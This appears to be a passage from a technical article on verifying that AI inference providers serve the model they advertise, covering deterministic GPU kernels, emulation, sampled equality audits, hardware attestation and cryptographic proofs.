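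When the chip and software are the same, the particular machine doesn't seem to matter. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, compared A100 GPUs rented from two cloud companies and got identical bits, even though the cards had different physical connections. An auditor can therefore rent the provider's type of GPU somewhere else. Software updates are less predictable. Moving from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100, while moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the activations by 1 to 5%.

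Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse, a set of matrix multiplication kernels designed to produce the same bits on different types of GPU. They avoid tensor cores and do the arithmetic on the GPU's general-purpose cores, which follow IEEE 754 exactly. They keep the weights in bf16 and widen them to FP32 just before multiplying. The order of addition depends only on the size of the matrices.

ReproFuse also avoids *autotuning*, in which software times several kernel settings on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. In tests on an A100, an L40S and an H100, one autotuner picked the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix sizes. On a single GPU, repeating the search changed the settings for one of the nine sizes.

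With ReproFuse, the seven test multiplications that had differed under Nvidia's library gave identical bits on all three GPUs. The researchers then ran three whole models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding. Only one of about 6,100 problems produced different text on different GPUs.

The logits can still differ when the text is identical, because ReproFuse leaves the attention kernels unchanged. The gap between the top two logits matched to the last bit between the A100 and L40S at 98.4% of positions. On the H100, for which vLLM selects different kernels, it matched the other GPUs at only 9.6%. An auditor comparing log probabilities between these chips would still need a tolerance, though a very small one.

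Avoiding tensor cores gives up much of a modern GPU's speed. In these tests the L40S ran most layers faster than the more powerful H100, whose main advantage is its tensor cores. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, an earlier method from Yuan and colleagues that also computes in FP32 but reads every weight at twice the width.

Cankaya imitates each GPU in software on ordinary processors. The program copies the order of addition in the kernels and the rounding inside the tensor cores. Some GPU instructions only approximate functions such as exponentials, so Cankaya recorded their results for every possible input in tables, one of which takes up 4 gigabytes. The program reproduced all 71 million values tested from the attention block of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model at a length of 4,000 tokens. It also exactly matched the output of the model's other main block on four types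 of Nvidia GPU.

The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading open models, although Cankaya expects that supporting them will require no new kinds of arithmetic. It also cannot reproduce some of the kernels that Nvidia's library uses on the H100 for texts under about 250 tokens.

Emulation is slow, but an auditor only needs to recompute a sample of responses. If a provider misreports one response in 1,000, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one misreported response, however much traffic the provider handles. Cankaya estimates that recomputing such a sample every day for a model with 100 billion active weights would take about three server processors, or around 30 after allowing for the extra computation needed to imitate the GPU.

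### What does an auditor gain?

If the auditor and the provider run the same weights and software on the same type of chip, and both use deterministic inference, the statistical test is replaced by an equality check, which needs no threshold and produces no false positives.

An equality check is much more sensitive. Karvonen and colleagues needed thousands of tokens to detect an 8-bit KV cache reliably, because it changed only 4% of them. An equality check needs only one differing token. If tokens were independent, the auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing one within about 75 tokens. Mismatches cluster, so a real audit would need somewhat more.

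Some deterministic systems also let the auditor replay an answer quickly through prefill, without the usual rounding differences between prefill and decode. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers per model with known seeds, then recomputed them with the same kernels and fixed values. Every log probability matched to the last bit. CoRun probably doesn't allow this shortcut, because it uses different batch shapes for prefill and decode. An auditor would have to generate the answer again the same way.

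All of this depends on the provider's cooperation. The provider has to disclose the GPU type, the engine version, how it splits the model and, for Detent, the fixed values. It also has to run the deterministic system on ordinary traffic. If customers must ask for a repeatable answer, as with LLM-42, a dishonest provider could serve the advertised model on those requests and a cheaper one on the rest.

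Few providers have an obvious reason to accept even a small slowdown for this purpose. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that deterministic inference was used mainly for debugging and verification. Reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on answers it has just generated, may provide a stronger motive. Training can collapse if the serving and training software compute different probabilities for the same answer. DeepSeek has built deterministic and batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models, and Cankaya notes that the company reports little overhead.

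Cankaya argues that ordinary inference is repeatable without special kernels if the provider records everything that affects rounding. Most of these factors, such as the chip and software versions, rarely change. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one whole number for each pass through the model. The auditor can then rerun a request in a batch of the same size and fill the rest with any text, since the content of the other requests never affected the result in Cankaya's tests. A false record wouldn't help a dishonest provider much, because the replay would normally fail to match.

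On a busy server, if prefill and decode share a pass, the provider also has to log the phase and length of every request in that pass. Zhao and colleagues' observation about attention suggests that lengths can matter even during pure decode. Some kernels also give different results when nothing has changed, because they use atomic adds. Cankaya could not reproduce the output of Kimi K2 Thinking for this reason and traced the problem to the code that unpacks the model's 4-bit weights.

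An equality check can also fail because of a bug in the serving software. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode gave repeatable sampled answers when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling. But when one other request used greedy decoding or top-p, the answers changed in all 20 tests. On a public server, where customers choose their own settings, an auditor who trusted this mode could accuse an honest provider because of another customer's request.

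New kernels can introduce the same kind of fault. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined published GPU kernels written by AI agents and found that 19 of the 83 that process batches were not batch-invariant. When they added checks for batch invariance to three such agents, the share of new kernels that passed rose from 68% to 92%, and the kernels kept most of their speed. A provider that switches to a faster kernel without a similar check could lose exact repeatability and only find out when an audit fails.

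### Checking the machine instead of the output

*Hardware attestation* avoids noise because it doesn't compare outputs. The model runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software and weights loaded there, and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one expected for the advertised model. Nvidia offers this on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and on its newer Blackwell GPUs.

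Cai and colleagues measured the cost for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

They consider the last row the most relevant, since providers serve many customers at once and charge by the token. A 3% loss is smaller than that of almost any deterministic system. However, the test used a small model on a single GPU, so it doesn't include the overhead of protecting data that passes between GPUs.

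Attestation can also produce false positives. Changing a single byte of the software changes its hash, so a harmless update looks the same as a substitution until someone approves the new version. The provider's software should also be open to inspection, because otherwise the customer can't tell which code a hash represents. The weights can stay secret, but someone has to vouch that their hash belongs to the advertised model.

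Cai and colleagues point out that attestation moves the customer's trust from the provider to the chip's manufacturer. The provider still physically holds the machine, and if it extracted the secret key, it could sign any hash. The customer also needs to know that the answer came from the attested machine. Otherwise a provider could keep one attested server for inspections and send ordinary requests elsewhere. Ending the encrypted connection inside the protected area prevents this.

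A valid attestation also doesn't show that the software works correctly. A program with Anthropic's sampling bug would still have passed attestation.

### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The provider first commits to a set of weights, then proves that those weights produced the answer without revealing the weights. Cai and colleagues describe the overhead as substantial for large models. Cankaya says performance has improved significantly, but that the proofs require deterministic arithmetic. A proof covers one exactly defined calculation. If the batch size changes the rounding, the served answer may come from a slightly different calculation, and an honest provider could be unable to prove its own output. The provider therefore has to make the arithmetic deterministic or, as Song proposes, prove only that each step stayed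 within a rounding allowance. The auditor would then again have to decide how large an allowance to accept.
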